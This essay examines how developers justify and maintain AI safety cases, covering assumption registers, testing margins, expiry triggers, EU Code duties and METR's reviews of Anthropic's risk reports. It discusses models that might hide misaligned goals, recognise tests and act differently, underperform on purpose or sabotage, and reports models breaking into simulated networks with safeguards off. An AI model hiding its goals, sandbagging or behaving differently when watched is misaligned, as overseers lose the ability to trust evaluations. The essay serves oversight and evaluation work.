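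That verdict is less useful for deciding what to do next. A safety case is unsupported whether it has one open doubt or twenty, but a developer with a month to work on it needs to know which doubts matter most. Rough probabilities can help the developer choose, even if they are too unreliable to justify deployment.

### Starting from cautious beliefs

Bayesian methods start with a prior, the assessor's beliefs before testing, and update it with the results. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, which is more than most experts can honestly provide. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 1,000. It then uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues,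 2011) presents an early version for experts who are unsure of their own claims.

Suppose the assessor with that belief wants to show that the rate is at most one in 100. In the worst case, there is an 80% chance that the rate is exactly one in 1,000 and a 20% chance that it is just over one in 100. After n successes, the confidence is:

0.8 × 0.999ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

Two successes raise an assessor's confidence from 80% to 80.3%, and 300 raise it to 98%. An assessor who began at 20% would reach only 79% after the same 300 successes.

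The method can seem absurdly strict. If the assessor wants to show that the rate is at most one in 1,000, the same figure as in the original belief, no number of successes will guarantee more than 80% confidence, because the remaining 20% might lie on a rate too slightly above one in 1,000 for any number of tests to reveal the difference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) defends this kind of result on the grounds that the method is only as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. An assessor who finds the worst case implausible can explain why and add that belief to the calculation.

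The objection that the result depends too heavily on the starting belief is harder to answer. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that the method could make testing driverless cars feasible if confidence is already relatively high. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), the mileage needed to support a low death rate was prohibitive under every method, and the conservative method required 10 to 20 times more miles than the others if 43 deaths occurred during the driving. A carmaker might base its starting belief on decades of engineering, but an AI developer has little to justify 80% confidence that its exercises predict real attacks. No formula helps if the model behaves differently in tests than in real use.

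The approach does offer a good rule for when a developer tries to fix a failure, for example by retraining the model. The rule is to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and to assume that the fix changed nothing. The 2025 article cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that this is more conservative than declaring the problem fixed and starting a new record.

### Grading confidence in words

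Reviewers can also express confidence without numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses five verbal grades. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) uses only "true", "false" and "uncertain". A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence points consistently one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the methods are sound. If a necessary claim is uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain too.

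They also restrict what a developer may simply assume. Someone must be able to enforce the assumption, or detect when it becomes false and respond, or it must be reasonable to require another party to control it. "The test system has no internet connection" could meet this standard. Entry A7 probably would not, because no rule can make forty exercises resemble a real attack, and a real attack might be the first sign that they don't. The claim of inability would then be uncertain, which seems right for an assumption with two successes.

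However, people who use the same words may not notice that they disagree. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, which failed partly because people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. "Uncertain" can also mean anything from a small worry to near-disbelief. Hafver and colleagues reply that any remaining uncertainty should prompt more work on the argument, and that numbers suggest more precision than the underlying knowledge supports. They have not yet tested their method on real cases.

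In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) propose a compromise in which assessors use words such as "high" but define each as a fuzzy set, a range of values that fit the word to different degrees. They also write out the rule for combining confidence in the lower claims, so that others can inspect it. Two reviewers who both say "high" can then check whether they mean the same thing, though the judgement behind the word may still be poor.

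Each assumption in the register should probably have a grade in words, the reasons for that grade, and a rough probability range for deciding what to test. Approval should depend on whether serious doubts remain, not on a calculated percentage.

### Which assumptions to test first

Barrett and colleagues recommend starting with doubts that threaten the logic of the argument, followed by those that would force the widest changes. They rank the rest by a score, shown here with equal weights:

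score = (probability that the doubt is right + gain in confidence from refuting it) ÷ effort

In their example, which uses invented inputs, the doubt that monitoring would detect a new attack in time scores 1.38, and the doubt that staff would follow the shutdown procedure scores 0.85.

Adding the probability and the gain is a mistake, because a doubt can score highly without mattering. If two doubts take equal effort, addition ranks one with a 90% probability and a gain of 0.01 (total 0.91) above one with a 30% probability and a gain of 0.5 (total 0.80). Multiplying correctly reverses the order, with scores of 0.009 and 0.15.

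The register allows a simpler version, because each entry already lists the conclusions and approvals that would be lost if the assumption were false. Multiplying their number by the chance that the assumption is false gives the expected number lost. The figures below are invented.

| Assumption | Chance it is false | Conclusions and approvals that depend on it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
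| The model behaves the same way when it recognises a test | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |
| The forty exercises stand in for a real attack (A7) | 40% | 3 | 1.2 |
| The evaluators drew out the model's full ability | 20% | 4 | 0.8 |
| Customers will not add hacking tools | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| The marking software works | 2% | 5 | 0.1 |

The developer should rank assumptions by both how doubtful they are and how many approvals depend on them. If doubt alone set the order, the developer would start with what is assumed about the customers, although only one approval depends on it. If only the number of approvals counted, checking the marking software might take as much time as checking test recognition. The count should include approvals that depend on an assumption indirectly, which moves shared causes up the list. If some approvals matter far more than others, the developer should weight them by the harm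 a wrong approval could do.

The time and money each check takes can change the order. Someone can check the marking software in an afternoon, so it makes sense to do that first. The trial on the replica network might take months, and a clean result would add only a third success to A7's record. If the developer can't afford any test that could change its mind about an assumption, the money is better spent on making the safety case depend less on that assumption, for example by adding safeguards that would still work if the model turned out to have the ability.

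## Deciding when a recorded assumption has expired

A check on an assumption shows only that it held on the day of the check. Entry A7 in the assumption register depends on what models could do in October 2026 with a browser and two hours per exercise. If the developer gives its customers a better tool in December, the argument that relies on A7 may no longer hold, even though the wording of the entry has not changed.

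### What changes, and who notices

The table lists five changes that can make an assumption false, with the signal that would show each one.

| Change | Signal | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| A new model or a new version of the old one | A higher score when evaluators rerun the exercises | The developer's evaluation team |
| New tools, or software that lets the model work longer on its own | A product launch, or a customer connecting the tool | The product team or the customer |
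| New users, such as skilled attackers where the developer expected non-experts | Different kinds of requests | The team that monitors misuse, or nobody if the weights are public |
| Wider use inside the company | Requests to give the model access to more systems | The staff who grant access |
| A better elicitation method | Somebody else's score is higher than the developer's | Outside researchers, or an attacker who says nothing |

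Most of these people don't maintain the safety case. A product manager who adds a tool may never have heard of A7 and has no reason to tell the evaluation team. The register can help if it lists the people whose decisions could change each context factor.

A model can also change while keeping the same name. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. That difference could be luck, but the newer version also solved a second simulation, of an industrial control system, that no earlier model had solved. A register that recorded only the name "Claude Mythos Preview" would have shown no change.

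A better elicitation method doesn't change the model, so if it reveals an ability, the claim that the model lacked that ability was false from the start. The danger is still new, because attackers could make little use of the ability until somebody knew how to elicit it.

### The testing-interval assumption

Developers can't run every test on every version of a model, so they have to assume that a result holds until the next round of tests. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) relies on the assumption that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model Google develops before the next regular tests should reach the critical capability level, which lies well above the alert threshold. A later model may exceed the alert threshold, as long as it stays below the critical level.

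The card calls the idea behind this "approximate continuity", meaning roughly that capabilities grow without sudden large jumps. Continuity alone isn't enough, however. The gap between the two levels also has to be wide enough:

gap ≥ growth before the next tests + measurement error + later gains from better elicitation

The growth term is hard to estimate, as AISI's forecasts show. AISI measures cyber ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that models can complete reliably. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded that projection too.

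Suppose a developer tests every four months and uses the first estimate, that ability doubles every eight months. Ability would then grow by a factor of about 1.4 between tests (2^(4/8)), so the developer sets the critical level at 1.4 times the alert threshold. If ability really doubles every 4.7 months, a model could cross the whole gap in about ten weeks, and the developer wouldn't find out until the next test. The margin also leaves no room for measurement error or better elicitation. The growth rate should therefore have its own entry in the register, because a margin can expire even when the model it covers produces no surprising results.

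A developer can reduce this problem by scheduling tests according to what goes into a model as well as by the calendar, so that faster scaling leads to earlier tests. In the first version of its framework, Google aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Under the April 2026 version, Google can test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if progress makes the buffer look too small.

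An advantage of the testing-interval assumption is that the next round of tests checks it. Google wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. It then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluded that the model hadn't reached one. This is a single success, and it depends on the tests being good, but Google could build a useful record by publishing how far each model moved between tests and how much of the margin it used.

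The same tests showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of the critical levels on cyber attacks. Google could rely on the assumption only while the model was below that threshold, so it now had to check directly. It planned to test more often and work faster on safeguards. When it updated the model in May 2025, it repeated some of the cyber tests and found that the new version was still below the critical level.

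Later models stayed between the two levels. The model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents, puts both that model and Gemini 3 Pro above the cyber alert threshold and below the critical level. Once models have passed the alert threshold, it can't show that a newer one has moved closer to the critical level. Google would need a second threshold between the two to detect that.

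Google's framework also lets the company raise an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant. This may be sensible if the first threshold was too low. But it resembles changing a selection rule after seeing an unwelcome result, so Google should record the old threshold, the score that reached it and the reason for the change.

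### Margins against a moving target

Engineers can often choose a margin from past experience. Dyke builders, for example, look at past floods, and nobody is trying to make the river rise. But AI developers are trying to raise some of the same abilities that the margin is meant to guard against, as Barrett and colleagues objected in their review of Google DeepMind's safety case. A past growth rate reflects how hard the company was trying to raise those abilities. If the company decides to train its next model heavily on long independent tasks, the old rate is a poor guide to the new model.

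The developer knows about its decisions to start a large training run, or to train on a new kind of task, months before it has any test scores. It could recalculate the margin whenever it makes such a decision, before training starts. Outsiders usually can't do this because they don't know the developer's plans.

### From no successes to nothing but successes

A result from December 2026 shows how little warning a test can give. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, while the two newer models in the title did so in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

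OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra about four months later, in mid-November. Google DeepMind's scheming case was supposed to cover roughly the same length of time. AISI's chief executive said they had expected the network, which took them five months to build, "to hold for a lot longer".

The conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the main ones:

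- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for attacks and responding to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.
- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

The result therefore doesn't show that a customer could use the public version of either model to break into a real company. AISI also didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, the subject of A7.

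These conditions matter less for the comparison between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed with its safeguards off too. They could still have widened the gap if only the newer models could exploit the setup error. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that, according to AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

If a developer had used this network as its early-warning test and set the alert threshold at one success in ten runs, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it. The next model tested would have succeeded every time, so the margin would have disappeared between two rounds of tests.

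A model's success rate on a long task can jump after only a modest improvement in its underlying ability, because it has to get many steps right in a row. With 30 independent steps and no chance to correct mistakes, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 4% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 74% of the time. A test that records only complete successes therefore misses most of the progress a model makes before its first success.

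Tests that give partial credit measure progress that a count of complete successes misses. In April 2026 AISI reported results from an easier simulation with 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had never finished but completed 16 steps on average, half the total.

Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol was not starting from nothing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-6 Astra on graded cyber challenges:

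| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A developer who saw these scores would have known that GPT-5.6 Sol could already do some of the work. The success rate also at least doubled on every level except the hardest, so a margin that allowed for 50% growth would still have been too small. The difficulty labels are doubtful too, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

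The AISI result doesn't show that Google's margins failed, because Google's models weren't in the test and nobody had set an alert threshold or a critical level on this network. OpenAI had also noticed the change itself. In August, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its framework, and it then strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI says the new model refused 91.5% of requests in tests of jailbreaks that seek forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

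A developer that tests each new model thoroughly before release can catch a jump even if the margin was too small. The testing-interval assumption matters most for models that don't get those tests, such as minor updates and models that only the developer's own staff use. For these models, the AISI result is a good reason to distrust a margin based on complete successes and to shorten the interval when graded scores are rising quickly.

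### Indicators tied to claims

Makers of driverless cars face a milder version of this problem, because roads, traffic and software change after the safety case is written. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, recommends safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each attached to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, a carmaker might claim that its car detects pedestrians early enough to stop gently, and count how often the car brakes hard for a pedestrian. If this happens more often than the threshold allows, the claim is in doubt, even if the car has hit nobody.

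The threshold makes an indicator similar to an In²Test selection rule, since both can fail. An indicator keeps running after approval, however, whereas a team scores a selection rule once per run. For A7, the developer could use three indicators:

- The number of exercises that the current version solves in a monthly automated run. More than four triggers a review, which leaves a small margin below the limit of six.
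- The best score that any outside team has published for the model. More than six triggers a review.
- The number of customers who have connected the model to specialised hacking tools. A single one triggers a review.

All three indicators measure conditions that would make harm possible. A carmaker can learn from thousands of near misses, but an AI developer can't wait for near misses at power stations. The indicators are therefore only as good as the developer's understanding of how harm would happen, and an indicator that never changes may be measuring the wrong thing.

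In 2024 Buhl and colleagues listed when and how to update a safety case after deployment as an open research question. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, a paper from the same year by Cârlan and colleagues, proposes software that links indicators like these to the argument. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the software can show which claims are affected, and people then revise the safety case. This would save a lot of searching in a large argument. The software wouldn't help with an assumption that nobody has written down or found a way to measure, and Cârlan and colleagues stress that the original argument has to be right.

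For some events, such as someone stealing a model's weights or the company halving the number of people who review its code, the developer doesn't need continuous measurement. It only needs to have written down beforehand that the safety case no longer holds if the event happens. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends adding a part to the argument that explains what observed behaviour would make the case invalid. For a claim that a model lacks situational awareness, one such behaviour might be correctly describing a monitoring system that nobody had told the model about.

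As with In²Test's context factors, writing these conditions down in advance makes an awkward result harder to explain away.

### What the EU Code requires

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the most capable models, those that could pose large-scale risks. Before putting such a model on the market, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and give the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold.

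If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update the report and repeat the full risk assessment. The Code's other examples of grounds for an update match most of the changes in the first table: further training, additional tools, more computing power per task, new uses, and better evaluation methods. Serious incidents and near misses also count, even those involving a similar model from another company. Under this wording, the Zero Energy result might oblige other developers to review their own reports if their models are similar enough.

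Google's framework is narrower in one respect. Google repeats the full assessment for a new version of a model if it has meaningfully greater capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Giving an old model new tools or new users would not trigger a new full assessment, although Google also monitors its models after release.

The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the assessment, poor elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer can't judge that accuracy without a record of earlier predictions and how they turned out, which In²Test's count was meant to provide. The Model Report must also describe how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months. This gives the AI Office some of the information that outsiders normally lack when they judge a margin.

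The deadlines vary. If the developer changes a model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. When an update is needed for other reasons, it only has to revise the report within "a reasonable amount of time". For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools haven't changed. A developer that claims this exception is making another assumption, that these haven't changed, and should have to show how it checked.

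The Code doesn't specify how precise the conditions must be. A condition such as "the model becomes substantially more capable" might satisfy the wording, but it would be almost useless because nobody could tell when it had been met. A stronger rule would require a threshold, a data source and a named person to monitor it. Developers need to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where this helps assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may never learn how specific the conditions are.

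Developers can follow the Code or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Act's rules have applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them on 2 August 2026, with powers to request information, gain access to models and order recalls. In late 2026, a developer that relies on the Code but ignores one of its own conditions could therefore face enforcement action.

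### One trigger, from signal to decision

In this invented example, a security company reports that the model in entry A7 can solve 9 of the 40 exercises. The developer's evaluators had seen it solve only 3. The security company used its own software, which lets the model keep notes and retry failed steps.

| Day | What the developer does | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Receives the report, which crosses the published-score threshold | The source, the score and the settings |
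| 1 | Suspends the inability claim and both approvals that depend on it; turns on stricter refusals and monitoring for hacking requests; postpones a planned launch | What it suspended, who decided and when they will review the decision |
| 5 | Repeats the test with the new software and gets nine again; checks the marking by hand | Both scores, and a failure for the assumption that its evaluators drew out the model's full ability |
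| 7 | Writes a new assumption with a limit of nine exercises and plans a trial on the replica network | A new entry with no successes yet |
| 45 | Finishes the trial, in which non-experts complete 70% as many stages as the apprentices | One success for the new entry, because 70% is below the 80% threshold |
| 50 | Restores the inability claim but keeps the monitoring | The decision, the reasons and a new expiry date |

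A7 covers models that solve six exercises or fewer, and this model now solves nine. Under In²Test's three outcomes, this is a change of context, not a failure, so A7 keeps its record of two successes but no longer supports this safety case. The elicitation assumption did fail, which affects every other model the same evaluators tested. The developer should start with the smaller model whose safety case relies on the same exercises.

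The security company's result counts against keeping the approval, even though its software wasn't part of the original test, because customers and attackers can use similar software.

The developer suspends the claim on day 1, before it knows whether the report is right. Waiting until day 5 would avoid some false alarms, and waiting until day 45 would avoid more, but the model would meanwhile stay in use based on an argument that the developer has good reason to doubt. The developer can keep the model in use while the claim is suspended if the stricter refusals and monitoring are good enough to rely on.

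Frequent alarms would make this arrangement impractical. If each one took 45 days to resolve, eight a year would keep the claim suspended almost all the time. The developer should then make the safeguards permanent and base the safety case on them, because an inability argument that is suspended so often gives the safety case little support.

Some changes, such as an attacker privately finding a better way to use the model, produce no signal. So each entry also needs an expiry date, which should come sooner for assumptions about abilities that are improving quickly. If nobody has rechecked the assumption by that date, the developer should suspend the claims that depend on it, just as it would after an alarm.

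## Getting assumptions reviewed and acted on

A developer can suspend its own claims when an assumption expires, but it has reasons to leave an awkward assumption off the register or to accept a weak check. Someone outside the developer needs to examine the assumptions, and the findings need to affect what the developer does next.

The longest public record of outsiders reviewing such assumptions starts with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's risk reports.

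### METR's checklist

In the pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's judgement of the argument depended on facts that only Anthropic knew, so METR sent the company a checklist of ten assumptions and asked whether it could confirm each one, with a brief explanation.

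| Subject | What METR asked Anthropic to confirm |
|---|---|
| Training (1 item) | No training aimed to silently reduce a capability covered by Anthropic's safety thresholds, or would predictably do so |
| Abilities (2 items) | The model has no surprising features, such as a memory shared between many copies, and no abilities that depend on tools or settings METR doesn't know about |
| Written reasoning (3 items) | The model's written reasoning isn't misleading, the model doesn't do large amounts of hidden computation between words, and METR can read the reasoning in full |
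| Test results (2 items) | Nobody has seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training, and there is no known reason to think its results are especially misleading |
| Access (2 items) | METR has all the essential information, and enough access to match the best performance seen inside the company |

Several items require only that Anthropic is unaware of a problem, so a company that hadn't looked for one could truthfully confirm them. The item on deliberate underperformance is better because it also requires Anthropic to have run monitoring that should have detected the behaviour.

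METR published the questions but could not publish the answers, so the public doesn't know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed. To check the answers, the reviewers asked Anthropic to let its own employees read them, and arranged to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time of publication they had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's but is weak evidence on its own.

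Asking for more detail worked better. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble, and it is less reliable if training has shaped how it looks. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The company seems to have believed its first answer, so even a sincere confirmation still counts as an assumption until someone checks it.

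The reviewers could not directly verify some of the evidence, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. They still agreed with the company's conclusion, but suggested that it spell out which evidence was critical, so that readers would know which errors would change the conclusion. The "what falls if it is false" field in the assumption register serves this purpose.

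### Right conclusion, weak support

Two METR reviews from 2026 concern Claude Opus 4.6. The *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* appeared in March. The *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* appeared in May and covers the danger that a model could automate research in AI or in fields such as biology.

| | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the reviewers agree that the risk is very low? | Yes | Yes |
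| Did Anthropic's report support that conclusion? | Mostly, but several subclaims were weak | No |
| What outside evidence did they rely on? | Weeks of public use without major incidents | Months of public use without credible reports of automated research, and METR's own tests |

In March the reviewers' main doubt was about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. They rated their agreement with this claim "uncertain", because the model might recognise the tests and because they knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR also noted that Anthropic never specified what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals, so the assumption had no threshold to record in a register.

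Another assumption was missing from the Opus 4.6 report. In the 2025 pilot report, Anthropic had listed the claims that had to stay true for its assessment to cover later models. One was that no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker. The revised Opus 4.6 report of 3 March still left this out, so METR asked Anthropic to put it back. If another developer did start using Claude heavily, nobody relying on the newer report would know that part of its argument had become weaker.

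Anthropic told the reviewers privately that its experiment on completing suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model probably performed worse than reported. The reviewers sensibly became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

The May review found bigger gaps in the argument. Anthropic had used AI research as an "early proxy" for other kinds of research, which assumes that a model unable to automate AI research can't automate dangerous work in other fields either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. Anthropic had also assumed that ruling out full automation was enough. The reviewers objected that a model that ran all the experiments while people chose the direction could still speed up AI progress dramatically.

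The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, and its most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The survey couldn't establish that the risk was very low, because the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which an employee would have chosen whether they thought the chance was 45% or zero.

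Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR had missed this error in its March review, where it wrote that all five changed their answers, and found it in the next outside review.

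Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers is a problem even if nobody pressed them to change their minds, because some of the other 11 might have become more worried if Anthropic had asked them to reconsider too. An In²Test record would have the same problem if a team rechecked its data only after a rule failed.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The evidence from public use is real, but it came after the model's release, so it could not have justified releasing it. It also shows little about rare catastrophes, and no such evidence exists for a model used only by the company's own staff. It is therefore useful to score the conclusion separately from its support. If Anthropic used the same survey for its next model, the fact that Opus 4.6 turned out to be safe would be a poor reason to trust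 the result.

### More access, fewer details in public

Anthropic has since been more explicit about some of its assumptions. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) numbers its claims about misalignment, and one of them is "Threat modeling is sufficient". This closely matches the first assumption on Barnett and Thiergart's list, and stating it as a claim gives reviewers something specific to challenge. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

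Outsiders could check more in some reviews than in others. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten working days of access. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of the evaluation, but METR approved the final version.

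Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic could also veto the March and May reviews, but it let METR say publicly that those reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had not been published.

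In October 2026 Anthropic started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Evaluators can then check an assumption themselves instead of asking the company to confirm it, which addresses the main weakness of a checklist.

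METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared in November, nearly four months after that date.

Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators were able to describe where the redactions mattered, so readers can at least see how much is missing.

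The private documents also showed more doubt than the public ones. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the real figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

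Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's Ajeya Cotra went further and concluded from the November findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

So far, outside review has depended largely on the company's willingness. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, can request an external review of a risk report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report.

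### Scoring what companies put in writing

METR's reviews show how one company handled its assumptions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), the nonprofit SaferAI rated the published safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. It scored each criterion as a percentage and combined the weighted scores into an overall score. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

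One criterion is whether a developer outlines the assumptions behind its safety arguments. The 50% mentioned earlier went to a developer that acknowledged such assumptions without listing them. That seems generous, and it is well above any company's overall score.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, partly because they used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Google DeepMind's external reviewers had the same problem with "severe harm". Reviewers can't disprove an assumption that risk will stay below a severe level if nobody has defined that level.

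The ratings measure whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good or whether the company keeps it. A developer could raise its score by publishing a long list of false assumptions. Still, anyone can easily check whether a list is missing, so that is a reasonable place to start.

California's SB-53 may discourage companies from being specific. SaferAI's raters point out that it requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that writes "we will pause if this assumption fails" risks a fine that it could avoid by writing "we may consider pausing". Most of the frameworks use noncommittal language like this for important decisions.

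### Stopping when an assumption lacks support

Barnett and Thiergart would remove that discretion. They would make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and they suggest that regulators could halt development, and some deployments, if the list of assumptions is missing or outside experts find the justifications inadequate. High-risk development could continue only if the experts judged that the assumptions held "with very high probability". Developers could still run evaluations, but they could not use the results to argue that a system is safe unless their assumptions were justified.

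The rule would be much stricter than it sounds. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that nobody can yet rigorously justify the assumption that dangerous capabilities can't appear without their precursors. If regulators had applied the rule in 2024, when Barnett and Thiergart proposed it, it would have stopped any high-risk project that depended on this assumption until the science improved.

Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the next models are. A pause would delay whatever good those models would do. If only some countries imposed it, developers elsewhere could take the lead, perhaps with less care. Barnett and Thiergart don't weigh these drawbacks. But continuing could do far more harm than pausing if one of the assumptions is false and the damage can't be undone.

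Developers have shown they can at least slow down. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for good results, after a series of misalignment incidents. Slowing one type of training is a much smaller step than halting development.

The May 2026 review shows how hard the rule would be to apply. METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still believed that the risk was very low. Under a strict version of the rule, Anthropic would have had to stop work over gaps in its written argument, including a missing justification for an assumption that the reviewers thought was probably true. But a company facing a shutdown would surely have surveyed more than 16 people and justified its proxy before submitting the report, so the threat alone might prevent most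 of these gaps.

Experts would also need a standard for "inadequate". Because small doubts add up, they would have to judge the assumptions together as well as individually. The rule would give developers a reason to leave doubtful assumptions off the list. The experts could reduce this incentive by starting from a standard list, such as Barnett and Thiergart's ten, and asking about any assumptions the developer left out.

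A less drastic rule would stop only what depends on the unsupported assumption. In the entry A7 example, the developer suspended two approvals and postponed a launch while it investigated. A regulator could require the same, set a deadline for supplying the missing evidence, and reserve a full halt for assumptions that the safety of continued training depends on. This would be cheaper, and experts would probably be more willing to find a justification inadequate if their verdict didn't shut down the company.

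### What to keep from attackers

Barnett and Thiergart would let developers withhold information that might alert attackers to new threats. That exception is sensible, but it wouldn't cover most of Anthropic's redactions in the public version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. METR found that Anthropic had made four of the five redactions to protect intellectual property and one for public safety.

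Commercial and safety reasons for redaction can overlap. Anthropic described its redactions from the November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping this information secret protects the company's lead, and anyone who worries about the pace of AI development might also want it kept from competitors.

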